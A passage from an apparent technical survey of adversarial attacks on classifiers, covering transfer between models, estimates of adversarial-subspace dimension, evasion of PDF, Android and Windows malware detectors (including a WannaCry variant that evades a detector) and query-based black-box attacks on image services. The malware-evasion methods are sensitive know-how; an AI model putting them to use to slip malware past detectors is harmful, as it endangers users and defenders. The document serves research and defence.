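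- In feature space, the classifier's weights point roughly from one class mean to the other. The cosine between the two directions, Δ, has to be much larger than the model's error rate.
- Shifting the input along δ moves its features mainly in the direction between the class means in feature space, and far enough.

If both conditions hold, the shift has a nonzero probability of fooling the model. This conclusion is weak because it gives no minimum success rate, but it follows from properties of the data and the features, without assumptions about how the model was trained.

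The proof requires the features to move forward by at least 1 plus (1 − Δ)/Δ times their sideways movement, where distances are in units of half the gap between the feature means. The factor (1 − Δ)/Δ is too small because the proof wrongly assumes that the weights' cosine with the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.55, the factor should be 1.52 instead of 0.82. The argument still works with the corrected factor, but fewer models may satisfy the condition.

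The table shows the results on 3s and 7s for a shift with an L2 norm of 4. The last column uses the condition as printed.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, shifted | Δ | Second condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

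Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the shift made three of the four models useless. People could still read the digits, although some had a faint trace of the other digit over them. The convolutional network lost the least accuracy, and convolutional networks had also shared the fewest directions.

With all ten digits and an L∞ budget of 0.3, shifting inputs towards the mean of another class reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. On DREBIN, the same method with features rounded to 0 or 1 changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average. It reduced the linear model's accuracy to 65% and the network's to 72%.

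An attacker with enough labelled data to estimate the class means therefore does not need a surrogate on simple tasks. The result also partly explains why attacks transfer, because different models rely on the same difference between the class means.

### Two fragile models without a shared attack

The hypothesis does not always hold. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an altered version of MNIST. They began with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguish 3s from 7s, each with an accuracy above 98%. A quadratic model can use products of two pixels as well as single pixels. Gradient perturbations with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time.

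They then let pixels take negative values and changed two pixels near the centre of every image. In a 3, one of these pixels is positive and the other negative, while in a 7 both have the same sign. Their product is therefore negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so its sign predicts the class perfectly.

The linear model can't use this signal because each of the two pixels is positive about as often in 3s as in 7s, and no weighted sum of them separates the classes. The linear model still relies on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model learns the product of the two pixels.

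Small perturbations still fool both models, but they are different perturbations. An ordinary gradient perturbation fools the linear model and leaves the quadratic one unaffected. The attacker can fool the quadratic model by reversing the sign of the product, for which it is enough to flip one of the two pixels, and the linear model barely notices. (The paper speaks of flipping the sign of both, which would leave the product as it was.)

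The example refutes the hypothesis because both models are accurate and fragile, yet neither model's adversarial examples fool the other. As a defence, it would work only against attackers who choose the wrong type of surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues point out that combining the two perturbations fools both models, so an attacker with a surrogate of each type would still succeed. The signal is also artificial, and they left open whether any real dataset contains something similar.

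### Other measures of dimension

Later estimates of how many dimensions adversarial examples occupy range from one to several dozen, partly because researchers measured different things. The gradient-aligned count concerns a single image, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and others had compared many images in 2016. They studied universal perturbations, fixed patterns that each fool a network on most images when added to them. To explain why such patterns exist, they collected the most direct directions to the boundary from many images. These directions were strongly correlated, and most of them lay in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. A network can thus have many adversarial directions at each image while the most direct one varies little between images.

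*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead confines an iterative attack to a randomly chosen subspace and varies the number of dimensions. Under the linear approximation, the gradient's projection onto a random subspace with m of the d dimensions typically has √(m/d) of the gradient's full length. The attack works if this fraction is at least α, which means that m has to be at least d/k. An input with more orthogonal adversarial directions can therefore be attacked within a smaller random subspace. For example, an MNIST digit with 44 such directions should be vulnerable to an attacker who can move it in only about 18 random directions, because 784/44 ≈ 18.

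#### Components of 264 attacks

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared 24 public models as surrogates by running 11 attack algorithms on each, which gave 264 perturbations for every CIFAR-10 image. Half of the models had ordinary training. The rest had adversarial training with L∞ or L2 perturbations, or training against natural corruptions such as blur.

For three random images, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. In each of the two adversarially trained groups, about 15 dimensions explained 90% of the variance. Each of these groups had only four models and therefore 44 perturbations per image, which can span at most 44 dimensions even though each image has 3,072 values. Algorithms that attack the same model also tend to produce similar perturbations, which would lower the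 number of dimensions further.

Perturbations made on ordinary models had less structure in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.23 and 0.24 within the two adversarially trained groups. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the set of ordinary models was larger and more varied.

Their defence gives indirect evidence of common structure. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist one attack algorithm run on four of the models, one from each group. The classifier labelled 90.3% of the images correctly under the worst of these four attacks and 88.6% under the worst of all 264. If the other 260 perturbations had pointed in unrelated directions, training on four should have helped much less.

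#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated dimension from the distances between an input and its neighbours. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point encloses four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block eight times as many. In m dimensions, the factor is 2^m, so the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance reveals m. For an input whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to r_k, the estimate is

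−1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) ]

The estimate is high when most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one, as they are in a high-dimensional space.

Ma and colleagues argued that normal images lie on surfaces of fairly low dimension and that adversarial perturbations push images slightly off them. An adversarial example would then have neighbours from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions. The team estimated the dimension around each image at each layer of a network, using as few as 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 images. The estimates were markedly higher for adversarial examples, especially in the deeper layers, and the team trained a detector on the difference.

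Although the paper uses the term "adversarial subspaces", all the neighbours in the estimate are normal images. The estimate therefore describes how normal images are spread around an adversarial example, not how many directions an attacker could move in.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that the value of local intrinsic dimensionality as a sign of adversarial inputs also depends on the attack. They trained a separate detector for each attack at each confidence level, so each was tested on the kind of example it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, detection of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 89% at a margin of κ = 0 to 40% at κ = 40. For an attack that also penalises the L1 norm, the rate was only 43% at κ = 0 under one of the two rules they tried for choosing the final example. When they trained on several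 confidence levels together, every detection rate was below 45%.

They also tested examples made on a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught just 1% of the low-confidence examples, but the target still classified 96% of them correctly, so the misses mattered little. The MNIST results at κ = 40 are stronger evidence against the detector. Carlini and Wagner's examples fooled the target almost 95% of the time, and the detector caught only 36% of them. The variant with the L1 penalty fooled the target 98% of the time, and the detector caught 31%. The detector thus missed most of the examples that fooled the target, which are the ones that matter in a black-box attack.

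#### Fifty directions on CIFAR-10

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, also looked for orthogonal directions, but without the linear approximation. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on for up to 50 perturbations. Each perturbation had to keep all pixels within the allowed range, because clipping them afterward could make the perturbations no longer orthogonal. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 images on two residual networks, with ordinary and adversarial training.

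The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. The perturbation was still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for networks with ordinary training, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for those with adversarial training. The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture did.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions in each space, using positive and negative coefficients. The boundary was usually nearby in these directions too, which the linear picture doesn't predict for the half that point against the gradient. But they recorded a distance only if the image reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. For the ordinary networks, as few as 40% of the sampled directions met this condition. The boundary is probably further away in the excluded directions, so the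 average distances are likely to be too low.

The results of Paiton and colleagues support the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad regions and are not isolated points. They also show that the large number of directions on MNIST was not limited to small networks or to the gradient-aligned method. However, Paiton and colleagues studied each network separately and did not test how many of the 50 directions would also fool another network.

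## Substitute attacks on malware detectors (2014 to 2018)

Tramèr and colleagues counted attack directions on Android apps by flipping entries in lists of features, without changing the apps themselves. Someone who wants to spread malware needs a file that evades the detector and still does its damage. Some of the best-known attacks on malware detectors altered only the feature lists, which limits how far one can trust their success rates.

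### From a file to a list of features

Most classifiers take inputs of a fixed size, but files vary in length and structure, so a malware detector first turns each file into a list of features. Static detectors read the file without running it. They might count keywords, note which permissions an app requests, or check which operating-system functions a program uses. Dynamic detectors run the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and record what it does, often as a sequence of API calls (requests to the operating system for services such as opening a file).

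*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) explains how attacking malware detectors differs from attacking image classifiers. Many malware features are yes-or-no entries, so they can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. The altered program also has to keep working, which is harder to ensure than keeping a picture looking the same. Most attackers therefore only add features, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF keywords.

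Features also depend on one another. A longer author name in a PDF makes the file longer, which changes the relative position of everything in it. An attack computed in feature space can therefore produce feature values that no real file has, and the classifier may give a different label to the closest file the attacker can build.

### PDFrate and the value of inside knowledge

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov used real files to test attacks on PDFrate, a deployed online detector that scored uploaded PDFs. PDFrate computed 202 features, such as keyword counts, file size and the length of metadata fields, and passed them to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. A file's score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

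PDFrate's developers had published descriptions of 135 features. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of them without breaking the file, though they could increase but not decrease 33 of these. They did this by adding content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate's feature extraction counted.

They compared four attackers, who all knew the 135 features. Each attacker trained a local surrogate, either on PDFrate's public training set of about 10,000 files or on the same number of files from other sources. Attackers who knew the type of classifier used a random forest, and the others used an SVM. The labels came with the files, so these surrogates were not substitutes as Papernot and colleagues use the term. The attackers sent PDFrate only their finished files.

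The imitation attack copies as many feature values as possible from a benign file into the malicious one. It repeats this for each of 30 benign files and keeps the version that does best on the surrogate. The gradient attack, which Biggio and colleagues had developed, includes a term that rewards resemblance to benign files. It needs a differentiable surrogate, so Šrndić and Laskov ran it only on the SVMs.

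They altered 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training set, 97 of which had scored 100%. The table shows the median scores after each attack.

| Known besides the features | Surrogate | Imitation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SVM, other files | 42% | 34% |
| Type of classifier | Random forest, other files | 37% | not applicable |
| Training data | SVM, PDFrate's files | not stated | 29% |
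| Both | Random forest, PDFrate's files | 28% | not applicable |

PDFrate reported a score and let the user choose the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as benign in every case except imitation by the attacker who knew the least.

Attackers gained surprisingly little from knowing more than the features. The SVM trained on other files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files benign before any attack. The gradient attack on this poor surrogate still lowered the median PDFrate score to 34%. The attack's pull towards benign files may explain much of this drop. If so, the result is due less to transfer than to PDFrate's reliance on features that are easy to imitate.

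The altered files often had feature values far from those the gradient attack had computed. In one case, the computed file size was −426,760 bytes, while the real file had 26,782. The computed values also gave the author name a length of zero but a total of 11 letters, digits and other symbols. PDFrate's score still fell, but such discrepancies can also make an attack fail. The service's developers had once tested an attack that gives the most important features random values typical of benign files. When Šrndić and Laskov repeated it on a local copy of PDFrate, it sharply reduced accuracy in feature space but was ineffective on real files. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and changing one also changed others.

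### Android apps with full access to the detector

Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks they had trained themselves on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. The full collection has 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and 545,333 yes-or-no features. Tramèr and colleagues later used DREBIN with 1,000 features.

They adapted the saliency-map attack so that each step adds the one missing feature that most raises the network's probability for "benign". The attack stops when the label changes or after it adds 20 features. They allowed only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, because an extra line there doesn't interfere with the app's code.

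Depending on the network, the attack let between 35% and 84% of previously detected malicious apps evade detection. For the architecture that Grosse and colleagues preferred, with two hidden layers of 200 units, the rate was 63% to 78%, with 11 to 15 features added on average. Malicious apps in DREBIN have 62 features on average, so the additions noticeably change the feature list, though not what the user sees.

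The attack was white-box and always took its gradients from the target network, so these rates are not evidence of transfer. Grosse and colleagues also changed only feature vectors and did not build matching apps, though such apps plausibly exist because they restricted their changes to the manifest.

They also tried using fewer features to make the detector harder to fool, but this usually made it easier, because each remaining feature had more influence on the label. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, the ones the attacker could add, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%.

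### MalGAN: a generator and a substitute trained together

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) reports the most striking numbers, using an attack called MalGAN against Windows malware detectors. MalGAN represents each program as a vector m of 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program uses a particular API function.

MalGAN has two small neural networks. The generator takes m and ten random numbers, and outputs a vector o of 160 values between 0 and 1. If a value exceeds 0.5, the attack adds the corresponding feature to the program, but it never removes features. The random numbers let the generator make different versions of the same program.

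The second network is the substitute detector, which outputs a probability D that a vector is malware. In MalGAN, this network learns to reproduce the target's labels, whereas the second network in an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to distinguish generated data from real data.

Take an example with four features, in which a malicious program has the first and the last, so m = (1, 0, 0, 1). If the generator outputs o = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), only the second value exceeds 0.5, and the altered program is (1, 1, 0, 1). The generator can't learn from this vector, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. To train the generator, Hu and Tan therefore give the substitute the larger of m and o in each position, here (1, 0.9, 0.4, 1). The generator adjusts its weights to lower the average of

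log D(max(m, o))

over the malware. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the substitute's output through the second and third entries into the generator. The other two entries stay at 1 whatever the generator does, so no gradient passes through them.

In each round, the generator alters a batch of malware, and the attacker has the target label the resulting vectors along with a batch of benign programs. The attacker then trains the substitute on these labels and the generator against the substitute. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute before attacking it, whereas MalGAN alternates the two steps, so its substitute keeps learning from the target's labels on the vectors the generator currently produces.

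Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs from a file-sharing site, about 30% of them malware. Their six target detectors caught about 92% to 96% of the unaltered malware in the test set. The table shows the share they still caught after the attack, first with MalGAN trained on the same programs as the target, then with it trained on different ones.

| Target | Same training programs | Different training programs |
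|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.19% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 0.16% | 2.11% |
| Logistic regression | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| SVM, neural network, vote of all five | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on MalGAN's examples, it detected all of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new forest, and within one pass through the data, the forest again detected none of MalGAN's examples. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result.

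### How much MalGAN's result is worth

The attacker in these experiments knew all 160 features. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could identify a detector's features by submitting test files and watching how the verdicts change, but they did not try this. Identifying thousands of features would be much harder, and MalGAN couldn't control any that the attacker missed.

MalGAN also changed only feature vectors. Hu and Tan did not build programs from the changed vectors, so they could not check whether the programs would run or whether the additions needed to build them would change other features. Such side effects had defeated one attack that modified PDF files.

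The generator could also add any number of the 160 features, and Hu and Tan do not report how many it added. The attacker could add any feature the detector used, and under the same condition Grosse and colleagues' much simpler attack had succeeded up to 99% of the time. The near-total evasion may therefore reflect an easy target as much as a strong attack. The paper does not include a test with randomly added features, which would have helped to separate these two explanations. It also does not report how often the detectors flagged benign programs as malware.

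MalGAN probably needed many queries as well. Hu and Tan give no number, but their set-up allows an estimate. In the experiment with shared training data, MalGAN trained on 60% of the 180,000 programs, or 108,000, of which about 32,400 were malware. If the generator altered each malware sample once per pass, the target had to label 32,400 new vectors per pass. The random forest's detection rate fell to about zero near the 40th pass, after roughly 1.3 million queries, compared with the 800 that Papernot and colleagues needed for their attack on Amazon. Against a real detector, each query would also require a file with the right features.

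One comparison does support MalGAN's design. Hu and Tan trained an ordinary substitute network on the random forest's labels and ran Grosse and colleagues' attack on it. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. When they retrained the substitute on the altered training programs at each step, detection of those programs fell to 46.18%, but detection on the test set stayed at 90.12%. Their explanation is that a substitute trained on ordinary programs poorly imitates the forest on the unusual vectors that an attack produces. Another possible cause is that Grosse and colleagues' attack stops as soon as the label changes, while MalGAN's generator keeps lowering the substitute's malware probability. Minimal changes had also transferred poorly between image classifiers.

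### Inserting calls into a running program

In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) objected that MalGAN offers no way to keep a program working and that GANs are unstable to train. They instead applied the older kind of substitute attack to dynamic detectors.

No suitable commercial detector was available, so the researchers built 14 of their own, including several kinds of recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time), random forests and support vector machines (SVMs). They started from 500,000 files, half of them malicious, and ran each in a sandbox for two minutes. The detectors read the recorded API calls in windows of 140 and labelled a program malicious if they classified any window as malicious. Their accuracy ranged from 86.18% for the SVM to 98.90% for the random forest.

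The attacker knew which calls the detector recorded and how it encoded them, but not what type of model it was. The attacker trained a small recurrent network as a substitute, using Papernot and colleagues' method of creating new inputs. The training set began with 70 sequences and doubled five times, to 2,240.

To alter a program, the attack picks a random position in a window, uses the substitute's gradient to choose which call to insert there, and repeats this until the target labels the window benign. It keeps all the original calls in order. Success rates were at least 93% on the neural networks and the random forest, and reached 100% on three of these models. They were lower on logistic regression (69.73%), the SVM (70.90%) and boosted decision trees (71.45%). The successful attacks lengthened the call sequences by less than 0.005% on average, or fewer than five calls per 100,000.

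The attacker checks each version on the target and keeps going if it fails, so these are not transfer rates in the usual sense. The attacker uses the substitute only to choose what to insert. Random changes succeeded 50.29% of the time on the fully connected network, compared with 95.66% for the full attack, so using the gradient roughly doubled an already high success rate on that detector. Rosenberg and colleagues say that random changes also did much worse than the full attack on the other detectors, but they give no figures.

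They also went further towards problem space than Hu and Tan by building a wrapper that adds harmless calls while the malware runs, without needing its source code. They ran all 18,000 modified programs in a sandbox and found the original calls unchanged, in the same order and with the same results. They looked more closely at one sample, the WannaCry ransomware. The modified version still encrypted files, and the detector that had caught the original labelled it benign.

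Detectors that combined several kinds of features were harder to fool. Using a smaller dataset, Rosenberg and colleagues built one that checked for 20,000 common text strings in the file as well as calls. Inserting calls succeeded 96.03% of the time against the version that used only calls, but 45.95% of the time against the combined one. Adding strings as well raised the success rate to 82.27%, but the attacker had to know and control both kinds of features.

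### Changing files without a substitute

An attacker who can query the target freely may not need a substitute. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used a genetic algorithm to search for PDFs that evade detection. The algorithm makes many random variants, keeps the most promising and varies them again. Their attacker didn't know the detector's exact features but could see its score for each file.

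The search inserts, deletes or replaces parts of a malicious PDF, using material from three benign files. A sandbox opens each variant and checks whether it still makes the same network connections as the original. Variants that have lost this behaviour rank lowest, and the rest rank higher the more benign the detector rates them. Each search ran for at most 20 generations of up to 48 variants, or up to 960 variants in total.

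Xu and colleagues ran the search against the local copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built and against Hidost, an SVM designed to resist evasion. The search found working variants of all 500 malicious files for both detectors. Against PDFrate, it took about a week on one desktop computer. Some files needed hundreds of changes, but many needed only one, and the same page insertion worked for 155 of the 500. In one example, adding pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43.

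The 500 files are a narrow sample. Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 files but observed network activity in only 1,414 when they ran them in a sandbox. After they rewrote the files and removed duplicates, 1,384 remained. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these. Hidost, which was built to resist evasion, detected only 502, so it missed nearly two thirds of the working malware before the search began.

The results also challenge the assumption that an attacker can only add content. Deleting content often breaks a malicious file, but testing the variants in a sandbox identifies those that still work. Šrndić and Laskov checked their attack files less strictly, using a scanning service that recognises malicious content without confirming that it runs in a real PDF reader.

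A detector that returns only a label gives such a search much less information. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes how Dang and others got around this for PDFs. They scored a file by comparing the number of changes needed to flip its label with the number needed to break its behaviour. They evaded the detector with every test file.

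Anderson and colleagues worked with Windows programs and assumed even less. Their attacker sees only labels, knows nothing about the features, and has no sandbox to confirm that a modified program still works. They used reinforcement learning to train a software agent, rewarding it when a modified file got past the detector. For each file, the agent picks from a fixed set of modifications meant to keep the program working. What it learns carries over to malware not seen in training.

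The success rates were far lower than in the other attacks. On ransomware, the agent evaded a detector made of boosted decision trees 12% of the time, and 8% after Anderson and colleagues retrained the detector on evasive files. They attribute the low rates to how little the attacker knows. This is plausible, but the detectors and files also differ from those in the other studies. The 12% may overstate the threat, since they acknowledge they could not guarantee that every modified program still worked.

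## Attacks that query the target directly (2017 to 2026)

Xu and colleagues evaded PDF detectors without a substitute by trying many variants on the target and keeping the best. Image classifiers allow a more systematic search because an attacker can adjust pixels slightly and measure how the target's probabilities change. With enough of these measurements, the attacker can estimate the target's own gradient and no longer needs examples that transfer from a substitute.

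### One pixel at a time

The simplest estimate uses finite differences. To find how the loss f depends on the i-th pixel value, the attacker queries the target once with that value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The difficulty is the number of pixels. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

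*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the slope for 128 randomly chosen input values at each step instead of computing the full gradient. This takes 256 queries. The attack updates only those values, then picks again. Its objective comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it replaces the logits, which the attacker can't see, with the logarithms of the probabilities. Trained networks often give one label nearly all the probability, and taking logarithms makes changes in the small probabilities easier to detect.

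For large images, the attack also reduces the number of dimensions by searching for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarging it to full size before adding it to the photograph. For difficult images, it raises the resolution in stages and concentrates on regions where the pixels have already changed most.

The table compares success rates with those of attacks on a substitute.

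| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Substitute, FGSM | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% |
| Substitute, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 33.3% | 26.74% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO clearly has the higher success rate, but it needs far more queries. The substitute's training set grew from 150 images over five rounds, which comes to 4,800 queries if it doubled each time. ZOO took up to 3,000 steps on a single MNIST digit, or 768,000 queries, and repeated the run up to nine times to find the best weight for the distortion. It also needed the target's probabilities, whereas the substitute needed only labels.

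ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries for each. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a substitute attack because they considered training a substitute impractical for such a large network. Liu and colleagues had already avoided that training by using public networks as substitutes, but their untargeted ensemble examples needed a distortion of about 17 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. ZOO's average L2 norm of 1.2 corresponds to about 0.6 on the same scale.

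Targeted attacks on ImageNet still required a very large number of queries. In one that Chen and colleagues report, the classifier labeled an image of a bagel as "grand piano" after 15,227 steps, or almost 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual increase in resolution.

### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They drew random noise vectors uᵢ, queried the target on both sides of the image along each one, and combined the results:

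g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

P is the probability of the chosen label, σ sets the size of the noise, and n is the number of directions. Each difference measures the slope along one direction, and steeper directions count more in the sum. For small σ, the estimate equals the true gradient on average.

A gradient estimate from few random directions is crude. With n directions in d dimensions, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about √(n/d), which gives 0.014 for 50 directions on Inception v3. The attack still works because it takes many steps and draws new random directions for each, so the errors tend to cancel while the small components along the true gradient add up.

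Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the attack to targets that reveal less. If the target returns only its top label and that label's score, the attacker can't see the chosen label's score on the original photograph. The attacker therefore starts from a picture of the chosen class and alternates between moving it closer to the original and raising the score, while keeping the chosen label in the output. If the target returns no scores at all, the attacker makes 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and uses the fraction that the target gives the chosen label as the score.

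Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service that Google had trained on its own data, using the version of their attack for targets that return scores for only their top labels. Google published no list of labels, and the service returned lists of varying length with scores that did not behave like probabilities. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that still looks like the original group of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. Much of the description was still right, since the other labels included "snow" and "winter". This result is for one picture, at ε = 0.1, and they give no success rate or query count for the service.

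*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) simplified the search further. Its attack takes one direction at a time from a fixed orthogonal set and uses the target's scores to decide whether to add or subtract it. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision and proposed it as a baseline because it takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

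*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original without estimating a gradient. At each step, the attack makes a random move that keeps the distance to the original the same and checks whether the target still misclassifies the image. If so, it tries a small step towards the original and keeps the result if the target still misclassifies it. A targeted attack starts with an image of the chosen class.

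The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. When far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them.

Every run begins with a misclassified image, so Brendel and colleagues measured how close the final image was to the original instead of how often the attack succeeded. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. This took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. Making a perturbation hard to see takes far fewer queries. In one targeted example, the starting picture, a Dalmatian, was no longer visible to people after about 10,000.

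The attack uses only labels, so masking gradients doesn't stop it. On MNIST, defensive distillation raised the median squared change only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10, it more than doubled but remained tiny.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, without using the confidence scores the service returned. They show five successful examples for each model but report no success rate or query count. Most of the perturbations had a mean squared change between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or a distortion of about 8 to 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. The upper end of this range overlaps with the distortion of the transferred images that Liu and colleagues had sent to Clarifai, so the direct attack did not reliably produce changes on this service as small as those it produced on local networks.

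Later label-only attacks were designed to use fewer queries. Many use a binary search to locate the boundary in each candidate direction. *ADBA* (2024) replaces this search with a simpler comparison. The attacker moves the same distance in two directions and, if only one fools the model, prefers that one.

### Paying once or paying for every image

The table sets these attacks on ImageNet networks beside Liu and colleagues' transfer from four public surrogates.

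| Attack | Output needed | Aim | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from four surrogates | None | Any wrong label | 0 | 94% to 100% |
| Transfer from four surrogates | None | Chosen label | 0 | 11% to 46% |
| Chen and colleagues | All probabilities | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All probabilities | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
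| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its probability | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Brendel and colleagues | Top label | Any wrong label | 1.2 million (average) | Measured by distance |

The networks and perturbation budgets differ, and the transferred examples were the most distorted. But when the attacker chooses the label, the advantage of querying is too large for these differences to explain. Ilyas and colleagues also cite the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved on Clarifai, which makes the gap look wider. The comparison is uneven because Ilyas and colleagues measured their own rates on a local network with known labels.

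Hiding the probabilities makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models at the time. At that price, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $28 with all probabilities, $119 with only the top one and $6,480 with labels alone. The last increase is 54-fold, about as expected when every score takes 50 queries.

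An attacker who uses a substitute needs to query the target only while building it. Papernot and colleagues used at most 6,400 queries to copy a hosted digit classifier, after which they could attack any number of digit images without further queries. A direct attacker needs new queries for each image, and thousands of nearly identical queries may attract attention. However, he knows when he has succeeded. An attacker who relies on transfer can also check an example with one query, but if it fails, the substitute alone gives him little idea of what to change.

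This makes transfer the better choice for an attacker who wants errors on many images and doesn't mind some failures, while one who needs a particular image to get a specific label has more reason to query the target directly.

### Surrogates as a head start

The two approaches combine well. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first try examples made on local models. If an example doesn't transfer, they use it as the starting point for a direct attack, which then has less distance to cover. They also use the labels they collect to tune the local models. An attacker who needs to succeed on only some images in a large batch can start with the most promising ones, and Suya and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of queries per success to a handful.

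A surrogate can also help during the search. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random search directions towards the surrogate's gradient. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the method first uses queries to estimate the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, so the attacker can judge how far to trust the surrogate.

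A surrogate can save queries even when its gradient is poorly aligned with the target's. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of ImageNet networks. By the square-root rule, an estimate from random directions needs about 60 directions to reach a cosine of 0.02 on a typical input with 150,528 dimensions. That takes 120 queries at two per direction, while a surrogate with the same cosine provides that alignment at every step without querying the target.

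The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries against three defences, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The attack in the last column uses no surrogate and relies instead on neighbouring pixels tending to have similar gradients.

| Defence | Random directions | With the surrogate's gradient | With the neighbouring-pixel prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.5% (3,126) | 61.4% (2,419) | 70.4% (2,828) |
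| Randomisation | 19.5% (3,259) | 60.4% (2,153) | 54.9% (2,819) |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3% (3,569) | 51.4% (2,858) | 83.7% (2,230) |

The surrogate reduced the average number of queries by 20% to 34%. The true saving may be larger, because the extra images on which it helped the attack succeed were probably harder. But the surrogate barely raised the success rate against the denoiser, and the neighbouring-pixel prior succeeded more often against two of the three defences.

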